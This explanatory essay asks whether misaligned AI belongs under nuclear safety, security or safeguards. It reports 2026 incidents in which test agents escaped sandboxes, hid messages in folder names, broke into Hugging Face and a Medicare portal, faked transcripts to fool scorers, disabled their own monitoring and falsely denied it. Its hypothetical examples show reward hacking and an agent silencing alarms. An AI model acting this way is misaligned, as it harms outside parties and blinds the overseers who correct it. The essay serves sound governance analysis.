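# Where misaligned AI fits in the nuclear scheme of safety, security and safeguards

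## What safety, security and safeguards mean, and the material they were built for

Nuclear governance is the set of laws, regulations and inspections that apply to reactors, fuel plants, radioactive sources and the material inside them. Practitioners divide it into three branches. Safety means preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. Security means preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorized acts, such as theft and sabotage. Safeguards are international checks that a state keeps its nuclear material in declared, peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, works in all three.

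Advocates of an international agency for artificial intelligence often take the IAEA, with its division into safety, security and safeguards, as their model. Misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, is hard to place in this division. The harm it does resembles an accident because no person intends it, but the system may also find its way around a barrier, as an intruder would. Which of the three categories covers it, if any does, depends first on how they are defined, and especially on single words such as "unintended" and "person".

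The reference text for safety and security is the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022). The IAEA issued this edition as an interim text and describes it as its first attempt at harmonized guidance for drafters in both fields. The two fields developed separately, each with its own standards, so the same word can mean different things in each. Safety specialists use "detection" to mean that an instrument registers radiation, while security specialists use it to mean noticing, and then confirming, that somebody may be committing a crime.

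### Safety

The IAEA glossary defines nuclear safety as achieving proper operating conditions, together with the "prevention of accidents and mitigation of accident consequences", to protect workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation risk. It defines an accident as "any unintended event, including operating errors, equipment failures and other mishaps", whose actual or potential consequences are more than negligible.

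Safety deals with harm caused by nature, machinery and honest mistakes. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (IAEA, 2010), written by a panel of safety experts, lists the causes that safety analysts study: earthquakes, tornadoes and floods; failed hardware; fires, broken pipes and lost power; and human errors such as applying a procedure wrongly. The duty-holder, the party the rules make responsible, is chiefly the plant's operator, because its staff can best see the risks there.

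The main tool is defence in depth, which means overlapping layers of protection arranged so that when one fails another makes up for it. To decide how strong the layers must be, the operator derives a "design basis accident". *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), a later report by two of the IAEA's advisory groups, explains the procedure. The regulator reviews the design basis accident, and the operator must then show, on conservative assumptions, that the plant would survive it without unacceptable radiological harm.

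The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan falls under the safety pillar. An earthquake and a tsunami knocked out the power for cooling the reactors, and three cores melted. Operators and regulators around the world responded with measures typical of safety work, rechecking plants against extreme natural events, bringing in emergency equipment and training staff to use it.

### Security

The IAEA glossary currently defines security as dealing with "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" that involve or target nuclear material, other radioactive material, or the places and activities connected with them. It also keeps, in brackets, a 2005 definition that referred to theft, sabotage and "other malicious acts". The newer wording is wider because it includes intentional unauthorized acts done without malice, such as a technician propping open a locked door to save time.

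Several terms used with this definition describe people who might commit or assist malicious acts. A *threat* is "a person or group of persons" with the motive, intention and means to commit a malicious act. Planners prepare for this hypothetical attacker. An *adversary* is an individual who actually attempts such an act. An *insider* is an individual with authorized access to a facility, or to sensitive information about it, who could commit or assist a criminal or intentional unauthorized act. Most insiders are ordinary employees, and a note to the definition specifies that an insider need not have any motive to do harm. An *insider adversary* acts with "awareness, intent and motivation", while an *unwitting insider* is exploited by an adversary without knowing it.

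Responsibility is more divided in security than in safety. The state writes a *design basis threat*, a description of possible adversaries that engineers use to design and test the plant's protection. According to the IAEA's 2023 report, it includes the number of attackers, their weapons and explosives, what they know, and whether they have help inside. The operator must be able to hold off attackers of that strength. The state has to step in against anything stronger, since it has soldiers, police, and intelligence that the operator never sees.

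Mock attacks show how the tool works in practice. At American nuclear plants, teams play attackers against the plant's own guards in what the industry calls force-on-force tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security* describes how these tests changed. At first, human referees judged who had yelled "Bang!" first, and each plant was tested about once every eight years. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US regulator began testing each plant about every three years, and the teams used laser guns instead of shouting.

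Safety and security use different methods partly because an attacker, unlike a flood, acts on purpose. The IAEA's 2010 report says that security events rest on "intelligent" or "deliberate" actions by people who mean to get round the protective measures. Safety analysts can often estimate the probability of a failure, but security analysts usually don't, because probabilistic techniques are hard to apply to attacks. This is probably because past pipe failures are a fair guide to future ones, whereas an attacker can study the plant and choose its weakest point. The 2023 report finds that the two fields are beginning to borrow from each other, so this contrast has softened. Safety staff also share what went wrong so that other plants can avoid it, while security staff restrict the same kind of knowledge to a few people so that adversaries cannot use it. Assigning a new hazard to safety or security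 therefore also means choosing how to analyse it and how widely to share information about it.

### Safeguards

The state is the party under suspicion in safeguards, the third pillar. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes safeguards as the technical means by which the agency verifies that states keep their safeguards agreements. The most important of these agreements follow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise under the treaty not to make or acquire them, and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

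Inspectors look above all for diversion, which is the removal of nuclear material from declared peaceful use by the state that holds it. Under the comprehensive agreements, material counts as diverted if it goes into weapons or leaves peaceful use "for purposes unknown", so inspectors can conclude that material was diverted without finding a weapon. They also look for misuse of declared plants. In the glossary's example, someone puts undeclared uranium into a reactor under safeguards, leaves it there until some of it has turned into plutonium, and takes it out.

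The state is responsible for declaring its nuclear material and answers for the declaration, although the plant's operator keeps the accounts. The tools of safeguards are those accounts, inspections, cameras and seals. In 2021, inspectors verified about 27,900 seals on containers of nuclear material and on critical equipment, the IAEA reported the following year. These tools do not physically stop a government from committing a violation. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) concluded that safeguards are essentially a verification system that deters violations through the risk of early detection by inspectors. The IAEA offers credible assurance but does not claim that it is absolute.

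### In what sense the material is inert

The three pillars guard against different parties, but they all deal with uranium, plutonium and other radioactive material. They also all assume that this material has no goals, which is so obvious that their definitions don't need to state it. The material is inert in the sense that it doesn't pursue anything or try to get around the defences. It can still react chemically, as plutonium readily does with air, and its physical behaviour is sometimes violent.

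Inert material can release energy violently through a chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If each fission leads on average to *k* further fissions, the rate of fission changes by a factor of *k*<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* generations. At *k* = 1, a reactor runs steadily. At *k* = 1.01, the rate grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations, and each generation lasts a small fraction of a second. At Chernobyl in 1986, a runaway reaction of this kind destroyed a reactor within seconds.

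Such a reaction can grow faster than its operators can respond, but it does not look for ways around their controls. The value of *k* depends on the fuel, its arrangement, its temperature and any neutron absorbers present. Pushing in a control rod lowers *k*, and the reaction has no tendency to change in whichever direction would defeat the rod. This makes safety engineering possible in its present form. An engineer who tests a containment wall can rely on the result next year, because steam pressure does not depend on whether the wall is being tested.

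Security and safeguards do face opponents who respond. If the guards move to the north gate, a thief may try the south gate, and a government that knows where the cameras are can work elsewhere. But in both cases the intelligent opponents are people, and the material is what they want or use. According to the IAEA's 2023 report, specialists used to regard strong radioactive sources as "self-protected". Normal precautions against accidental exposure seemed enough, and security was hardly a concern. The rise of terrorism ended that view, since some attackers were evidently ready to die. The sources gave off the same radiation as before, but specialists now expected a different kind of thief.

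### What misaligned AI is

Developers shape a modern AI model's behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model's outputs score well on some measure. That measure is a proxy for what the developers want and can differ from it, so training may produce a model that is better at earning high scores than at what the developers hoped to reward. In a chatbot, the result may be no worse than flattery. The problem matters more in an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human supervision, because an agent can act on mistaken aims.

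Suppose a company has a computer program that fails ten of its automated tests. The company wants the program to work, so it tells an AI agent to make all the tests pass. The agent deletes the ten tests, and all the remaining ones pass. The company notices, restores the tests and locks the files. The agent then adds code that recognizes when a test is running and supplies the expected answer, without fixing the original fault. Both moves take some skill, and the agent makes the second in response to the lock.

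Saying that the agent's "goal" is to pass the tests means that its actions keep leading to that result as the obstacles change. This does not require the agent to have feelings, be conscious or bear anyone ill will. Whether such behaviour counts as *intention*, as the nuclear texts use the word, is a separate and harder question.

Misuse differs from misalignment in that the harmful goal belongs to a person, whom the police can look for. (Safeguards specialists use "misuse" to mean undeclared work at a declared plant.) If a criminal tells the same agent to break into a rival's server and it does, it has done what its user intended. An outsider who hides instructions in a document that the agent reads, and so turns it against its owner, is also misusing it. This looks much like the exploitation of an unwitting insider.

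Ordinary error is also different, because the agent's actions do not lead steadily towards the harm. An agent that misreads a date format may ruin ten thousand customer records, which is far worse than deleting ten tests. But if someone adds a check that rejects malformed dates, the damage stops, and the agent does not look for records that the check overlooks.

These distinctions are harder to draw in real incidents than in examples. The outcome here fits the definition of misalignment because neither the developer nor the user intended it, although someone could fairly blame the instruction, since the company did ask for passing tests. The first deletion alone would be weak evidence of a goal, because an agent might delete tests by mistake. The second move, after the lock, is better evidence, but a single incident seen from outside may not include a second move.

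### Where the definitions leave such a system

Safety seems at first to cover misaligned AI. A note in the IAEA glossary states that there is "not an exact distinction" between safety and security, and describes safety as the broader of the two because it deals with harmful consequences "whatever the cause". If the cause does not matter, safety includes harm caused by an AI system pursuing an unintended goal.

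The definition of an accident complicates this, because it requires an "unintended" event but leaves open whose intention counts. The glossary's entry for "event" is more specific. It covers any occurrence "unintended by the operator", including "deliberate action on the part of others", and the glossary calls this definition identical in essence to that of an accident. On this reading, an agent that switches off a monitor to finish its task has caused an accident, since the operator did not intend it. But a table under the same entry separates accidents, which have "unintentional causes", from unauthorized acts such as theft and sabotage, which have "intentional causes". It is unclear where the agent belongs in this table, because the examples of intentional causes are things that people do. The glossary also cautions that the vocabulary of event reporting does not match that of the safety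 standards.

The security texts have the opposite difficulty. The core definition names no actor, so on a generous reading "intentional unauthorized acts" could include those of a machine. The note beneath it narrows this to "intentional actions by people", but that need not be decisive, because the introduction to the IAEA glossary states that such notes are not part of the definitions. The supporting terms are a stronger obstacle because their definitions themselves specify humans. A threat is a person or a group of persons, and an adversary and an insider are each an individual. Where the glossary contrasts legal persons with natural ones, it equates a natural person with an individual. As the definitions are worded, an AI agent with full access to a plant's control systems is not an insider. It could not appear in a design basis threat either, since that document describes insiders and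 external adversaries.

Under a note on malicious acts, unauthorized acts with security implications may be intentional or unintentional, "as determined by the State". This gives a government one way to treat an AI system's unauthorized act as a security matter without first deciding whether machines have intentions. Doing so would stretch the text, though, because the examples that follow all concern persons: an authorized person who does unauthorized work, a person who holds material in order to commit a crime, and an authorized person whose poor control lets such people reach the material.

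The Stuxnet cyber attack led to the destruction of equipment at a nuclear facility, and the IAEA's *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* cites it as a successful attack on control systems. The same guide defines a cyber attack as a malicious act "carried out by individuals or organizations", which attributes the act to the people behind the software. This works well enough for Stuxnet, because the program served its makers' purpose. But a misaligned AI agent may cause damage that nobody behind it wanted, and then no individual or organization would fit the definition.

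Of the three concepts, safeguards fit misaligned AI least well. Diversion, misuse of a plant and non-compliance are all defined by a state's commitments under an agreement, and an AI system is not a party to any such agreement.

The 2023 report from the IAEA's advisory groups mentions artificial intelligence once, in a list of new technologies that concern both safety and security, so these gaps should not be read as a decision to leave AI out. The list includes AI as plant equipment, alongside digital process control.

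## What AI agents did in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person had told them to. Both companies published accounts of the incident, and OpenAI let outside investigators read the agents' records, so the events can be traced almost day by day.

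### The task

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent receives a program with a specified weakness and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally keep its models from high-risk hacking because it wanted to measure the most they could do, according to its first statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The agents were instructed to hack only the assigned program.

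Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. The agent could reach an internal server to install software packages, and that server could reach the internet. All the agents shared the server, although OpenAI meant them to work alone.

Some of the exercises were impossible because the specified weakness did not let anyone break in. OpenAI's main public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

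### Two months of warning signs

The trouble began in May, while OpenAI was training several new research models. According to OpenAI's technical report from August, on 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but it left a file behind. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May they had a working message board, and some had reached the internet through the server.

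OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this but did not connect them. One internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. By then, agents had gained administrator control of the server, and on 4 July their traffic disabled it. The security team took it offline the next day, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. The response leaders did not understand that the agents had been communicating with one another, and testing resumed on 7 July.

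Within about a day, agents found a different weakness in the same server and were back on the internet. They also rebuilt the message board, this time hiding messages in folder names. These were new runs, and the agents in July may not have known that anyone had closed the old route, so the case only partly resembles the earlier example, in which an agent found a new trick after the company locked its test files. OpenAI had trained their model during the weeks when the first message board existed, so the model may have learned to look for such openings then.

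### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents on the new message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

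According to a summary of the investigation by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), the agents took four hours to find a way to cheat, which was to produce the flag for any exercise without breaking into anything. That would have been enough to pass. But agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They spent the following days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version did not contain, and gained nothing in their scores.

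The agents' efforts were large and fairly well organised. Some agents tried to replace the target programs with weaker ones, and others tried to alter the records of their own actions or interfere with the scoring. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active. Some ended their own runs, at the risk of failing, so that the others could learn how the scoring program reacted.

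The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days agents used such credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its servers, take full control of at least one machine and download four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. The research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of this, and Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

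OpenAI at first explained the attack as a search for test solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, which fits better with their already having the flags. But the roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. Under both explanations, the agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in order to pass a test.

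The transcripts include the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model produces while working out what to do. They show that at least some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and continued. Other agents called the attack unethical and left, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. It is disputed whether such text is evidence of intention.

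The agents also worked on deceiving the scoring program. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and METR saw this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the examples were small trials. Both Greenblatt and OpenAI report little sign that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers.

### Who noticed, and how it stopped

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its detection system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged it. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the entire intrusion, and that the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. Its investigators had first tried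 to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators used a freely downloadable model instead.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were breaking into its research network, where they gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. This set off an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI had taken nine days from the first break-in on Hugging Face's servers to connect the attack to its agents. It announced its part on 21 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all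 work with the research model and locked away the model's weights.

It is hard to tell how much of the attack Hugging Face's defenders stopped and how much ended on its own. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish.

The known harm was limited. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. Agents also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers.

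Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said after OpenAI's announcement that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent." His remark was about the people at OpenAI and does not settle how to describe what the agents did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

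### What is known about the cause

OpenAI blames both its models' behaviour and the absence of safeguards. It names four patterns in the behaviour: cheating to earn a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals.

It traces some of this to training, in which agents sometimes earned rewards in ways that OpenAI had not intended. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which its tools did not allow. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received the reward. When OpenAI later searched its records, it found that probing of this kind had become more frequent during a training run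 that contributed to the research model, and that serious cases of unauthorized communication had also increased.

This is a plausible explanation, but the evidence comes only from OpenAI, since METR's inquiry did not cover training. OpenAI writes that rewards for cheating "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour, and that rewards for improvised communication "likely" made the message board a more obvious idea to the agents.

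OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI repeated the tests with the standing instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models normally have, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

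That result suggests that fairly ordinary measures would have prevented most of the damage, though not necessarily all of it. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers. This calculation is crude, because the agents recruited one another and a smaller group might never have formed.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The company paused part of its training for models it planned to release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and now requires monitoring of chains of thought whenever it trains or tests its most capable models with tools.

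### The United Nations panel's two readings

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. The panel devoted its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to the incident and published an advance version on 21 September 2026. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to dependably steer an autonomous AI system, hold it within limits or shut it down. The brief makes no recommendations and gives no probability or date for a severe case, but it reviews methods that governments might borrow from other fields, including nuclear power.

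Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, set out three conditions for loss of control in the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The AI system must have a misaligned goal, be capable of pursuing it, and be in an environment that allows it to do so. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". That description needs some qualification because the agents were taking part in a test with reduced safeguards, although the servers they broke into were in ordinary commercial use.

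The panel gives two explanations for what went wrong. Its default explanation, and the immediate lesson it draws, is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with what the models can do. The more serious explanation is that present training methods can give agents goals of their own, and lead them to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If the second explanation is right, the panel warns, safeguards that work today may fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them.

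There is evidence for both readings. The shared server, the missing monitors and the decision of 27 June to let the run continue fit the first. The rise in cheating during training supports the second, as does the speed with which agents found new openings after OpenAI had closed the old ones. Someone who prefers the first reading could reply that OpenAI had put the same vulnerable server back into use without understanding what the agents had been doing on it.

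Most of the agents were trying to pass the test, a goal OpenAI had given them, but by means it had not wanted. The phrase "goals of their own" better fits the agents that stopped working on their exercises and gathered access and credentials for the group. OpenAI quotes one of them as noting that it had "diverged" from its original task.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel has treated a failure of corporate oversight primarily as a failure of alignment, and that this draws attention away from the established law of corporate liability. The events of May and June lend some support to their argument, but a failure of oversight does not rule out a failure of alignment. If training gave the agents a harmful tendency, OpenAI, which trained them, could be answerable for that as well as for the weak sandbox.

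### Other cases of the same year

OpenAI's technical report describes the Hugging Face incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of events. Bengio said that it was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals. Other disclosures partly support him. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, a news analysis from September 2026, Anthropic and Meta revealed after OpenAI's announcement that their agents had also hacked companies during tests. In those cases the agents had internet access by mistake.

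OpenAI has since published a list of its agents' misbehaviour. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) that the list had reached 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The number depends on how hard the company looked and what it decided to publish, so it doesn't show how often agents misbehave or whether OpenAI's behave worse than others.

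#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during a task that had nothing to do with hacking. The *Government of Australia* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the incident to 18 June and records that the agent was researching public spending on medicines. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent opened both public and non-public files.

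The harm appears to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Hollingworth (2026) reported on 24 September, in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, that three other government systems may also have been affected. The government had learned of the breach only that month, and Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. Designing an oversight agency includes deciding who should be told of such a breach and how soon.

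The cause is unclear from these facts. The agent may have treated a closed file as an obstacle to finding an answer, or it may have misjudged which files were public. The case does show that an agent can break into a system without being told to hack anything, which the Hugging Face incident could not show.

#### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm had resulted. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reported the case on 5 August, when OpenAI disclosed further incidents of its own.

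The institute then replayed the scenario under changed conditions, which was not possible with the Medicare case. It described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In some replays the researchers told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

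This counts against the simplest explanation, that the model did not know it was doing anything wrong. It does not rule out that the model thought the whole situation was an exercise, since a model may not believe what a prompt tells it about who is real. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be partly due to their recognizing the test.

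In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This describes the behaviour in moral terms but does not explain how training produced it.

#### Weakened monitoring at OpenAI

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its AI agents' actions affected its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). Both agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and one later falsely denied having done so.

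This incident damaged the monitoring meant to detect harm. In July, OpenAI had left its monitors off during the tests, so it could reasonably expect to do better by turning them on. Turning monitors on offers less reassurance when an agent can weaken them. The false denial also shows why investigators cannot rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign", meaning that the agents were too persistent in carrying out their instructions. It added that it had no satisfying explanation.

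## The case that misaligned AI is a safety problem

No person intended the break-in at Hugging Face, the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal or the weakened monitoring at OpenAI. People who regard misaligned AI as a safety problem argue that harm nobody intended is an accident. They add that nuclear safety covers harm whatever its cause, so an AI system's unintended goal can count as a cause, just as floods and broken pipes do.

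This argument applies even if the agents are intelligent, because their goals come from training, which engineers design and can get wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) illustrates the gap between what developers reward and what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A model may also learn the wrong goal in training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

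An engineer would call both of these design errors. The people who train the system can correct them, for example by moving the coin around during training. Guards and police can do little, since there is no thief to catch and the threat of prison would not deter the agent.

### Where AI researchers draw the line

Researchers who separate AI safety from AI security tend to put misaligned AI under safety, but not always for the same reason. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two mainly by the direction of harm. For them, safety means preventing harm a system might do to the world around it, and security means protecting the system from malicious outsiders, so they list "uncontrolled rogue AIs" under safety, together with self-driving cars that hit pedestrians. They called the risk of AI systems seeking power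 or resisting shutdown "speculative and futuristic", which was a fair description in 2024 but is less so after the incidents of 2026.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead distinguish safety from security by the origin of the harm. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks. They classify both misaligned objectives and power-seeking as safety problems.

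They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Noise is a safety problem, and Alice can guard against it by adding a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob recomputes to see whether anything has changed. An eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose is a security problem. She can compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

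Both papers mention misaligned AI only briefly, so they are better evidence of how researchers use the terms than of how they should use them. Classifying problems by the direction of harm supports the safety view more firmly than classifying them by origin. An agent that breaks into another company's servers harms something outside itself, however deliberately it seems to act. Anyone who classifies by origin must first decide whether the agent's own behaviour could count as intentional.

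The label may also affect diplomacy. In past talks on nuclear risks, according to Qi and colleagues, the United States could often share safety techniques more easily than security techniques, because sharing the latter might have exposed weaknesses in its own systems. Negotiators had to specify which they meant, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both. Governments that treated misaligned AI as a safety matter might therefore share what they learn more easily. But a detailed account of how an agent escaped its sandbox could also help someone who wants another agent to escape.

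The *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues place loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. The word "safety" in the title is weak evidence that misaligned AI is a safety problem, because the report also covers malicious use. This classification is better evidence, because they had a category for malicious use and did not put loss of control there.

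Still, misaligned AI fits the safety category only loosely. They write that a misaligned system might give false information, conceal what it has done or resist shutdown, which a faulty valve does not do. They also note that a person could direct an AI system to undermine human control, which would be misuse. The report makes no policy recommendations, so its classification does not imply that a safety regulator should take charge.

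### Accidents in which no part fails

An agent that gets round a restriction may be working very well, although the word "malfunction" suggests that something broke. The traditional approach in safety engineering explains an accident as a chain of events, usually including a broken part or a human error, and tries to interrupt the chain with stronger parts and backups. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found this inadequate for complex systems that depend on software. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she proposed an alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which covers accidents in which nothing broke.

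One of her examples is an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave every setting as it was if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase, when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the settings, so the water stayed at a low rate, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air. Every component, including the software, had done what its designers specified.

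In STAMP, this is a failure of control. The basic concept is the *constraint*, a condition that must always hold, such as a maximum temperature. A *controller*, which may be a person, a program or a company's management, enforces the constraint through *control actions*, such as opening a valve. The controller uses *feedback* from the process to update its *process model*, which is its picture of the current state, and chooses its next action based on that model. Operators control the plant, managers control the operators, and regulators control the company. An accident happens when the controls at these levels do not enforce a constraint, whether or not a part has broken.

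A wrong model of a process can be as dangerous as a broken valve. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Staff were warming up a reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again. The two did react, and gas built up. An automatic system meant to keep liquid out of the exhaust then closed the gas's escape route. The pressure rose until the reactor exploded, although the safety devices had worked as designed.

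AI developers could make a similar mistake. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that a company may replace a model overnight but keep the monitors it tuned to the old one.

### The method applied to an AI agent

Engineers apply STAMP to a new design through System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They first identify the losses and hazards, then draw the control structure, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause each one. A hypothetical case shows how this works for a misaligned agent.

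A water company puts an AI agent in charge of its pumps at night and tells it to keep electricity costs down and avoid low-pressure alarms. The company wants cheap water at a safe pressure, since dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes when the pressure drops. The alarm sounds below 2 bar, but the agent is allowed to change this level because the sensors sometimes need recalibrating. It lowers the level to 1 bar and runs the pumps less, so costs fall and no alarm sounds.

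No part has failed. The gauges are accurate, and the alarm software correctly compares each reading with the level in its settings. The agent has used only permissions it had. The engineer who reads the morning report correctly sees that there were no alarms.

The loss to prevent is illness among the company's customers. The hazard, meaning the state of the system that could lead to this loss, is pressure below 2 bar. The constraint is that the pressure must stay above that level and that, if it does not, the company must notice and restore it within minutes. In the control structure, the engineer is above the agent, which is above the pumps. The engineer can stop the agent, but the engineer's only feedback is the list of alarms, and the agent controls what counts as an alarm.

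A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller omits it, takes it when it does harm, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or not long enough. Here the engineer fails to stop the agent because the engineer gets no feedback on the pressure itself and has a process model that equates silence with safe pressure.

The company therefore sends the raw readings to the engineer by a route that the agent cannot alter, and it withdraws the agent's permission to change the alarm level. It also installs a simple device that returns the pumps to a fixed schedule when the pressure falls below 2 bar. None of these changes requires anyone to decide whether the agent meant to deceive the engineer. The developer should still correct the training, because the agent may have the same tendency when it works for other customers.

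Carlucci and colleagues did a more realistic analysis. They studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One hazard they identify is that the company's safeguards no longer match what the model can do. The corresponding constraint requires the company to detect this and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. They also consider the case where a command to stop the agent arrives after the damage is done. The command may be late because a warning is waiting in a queue or because the company takes too long to decide.

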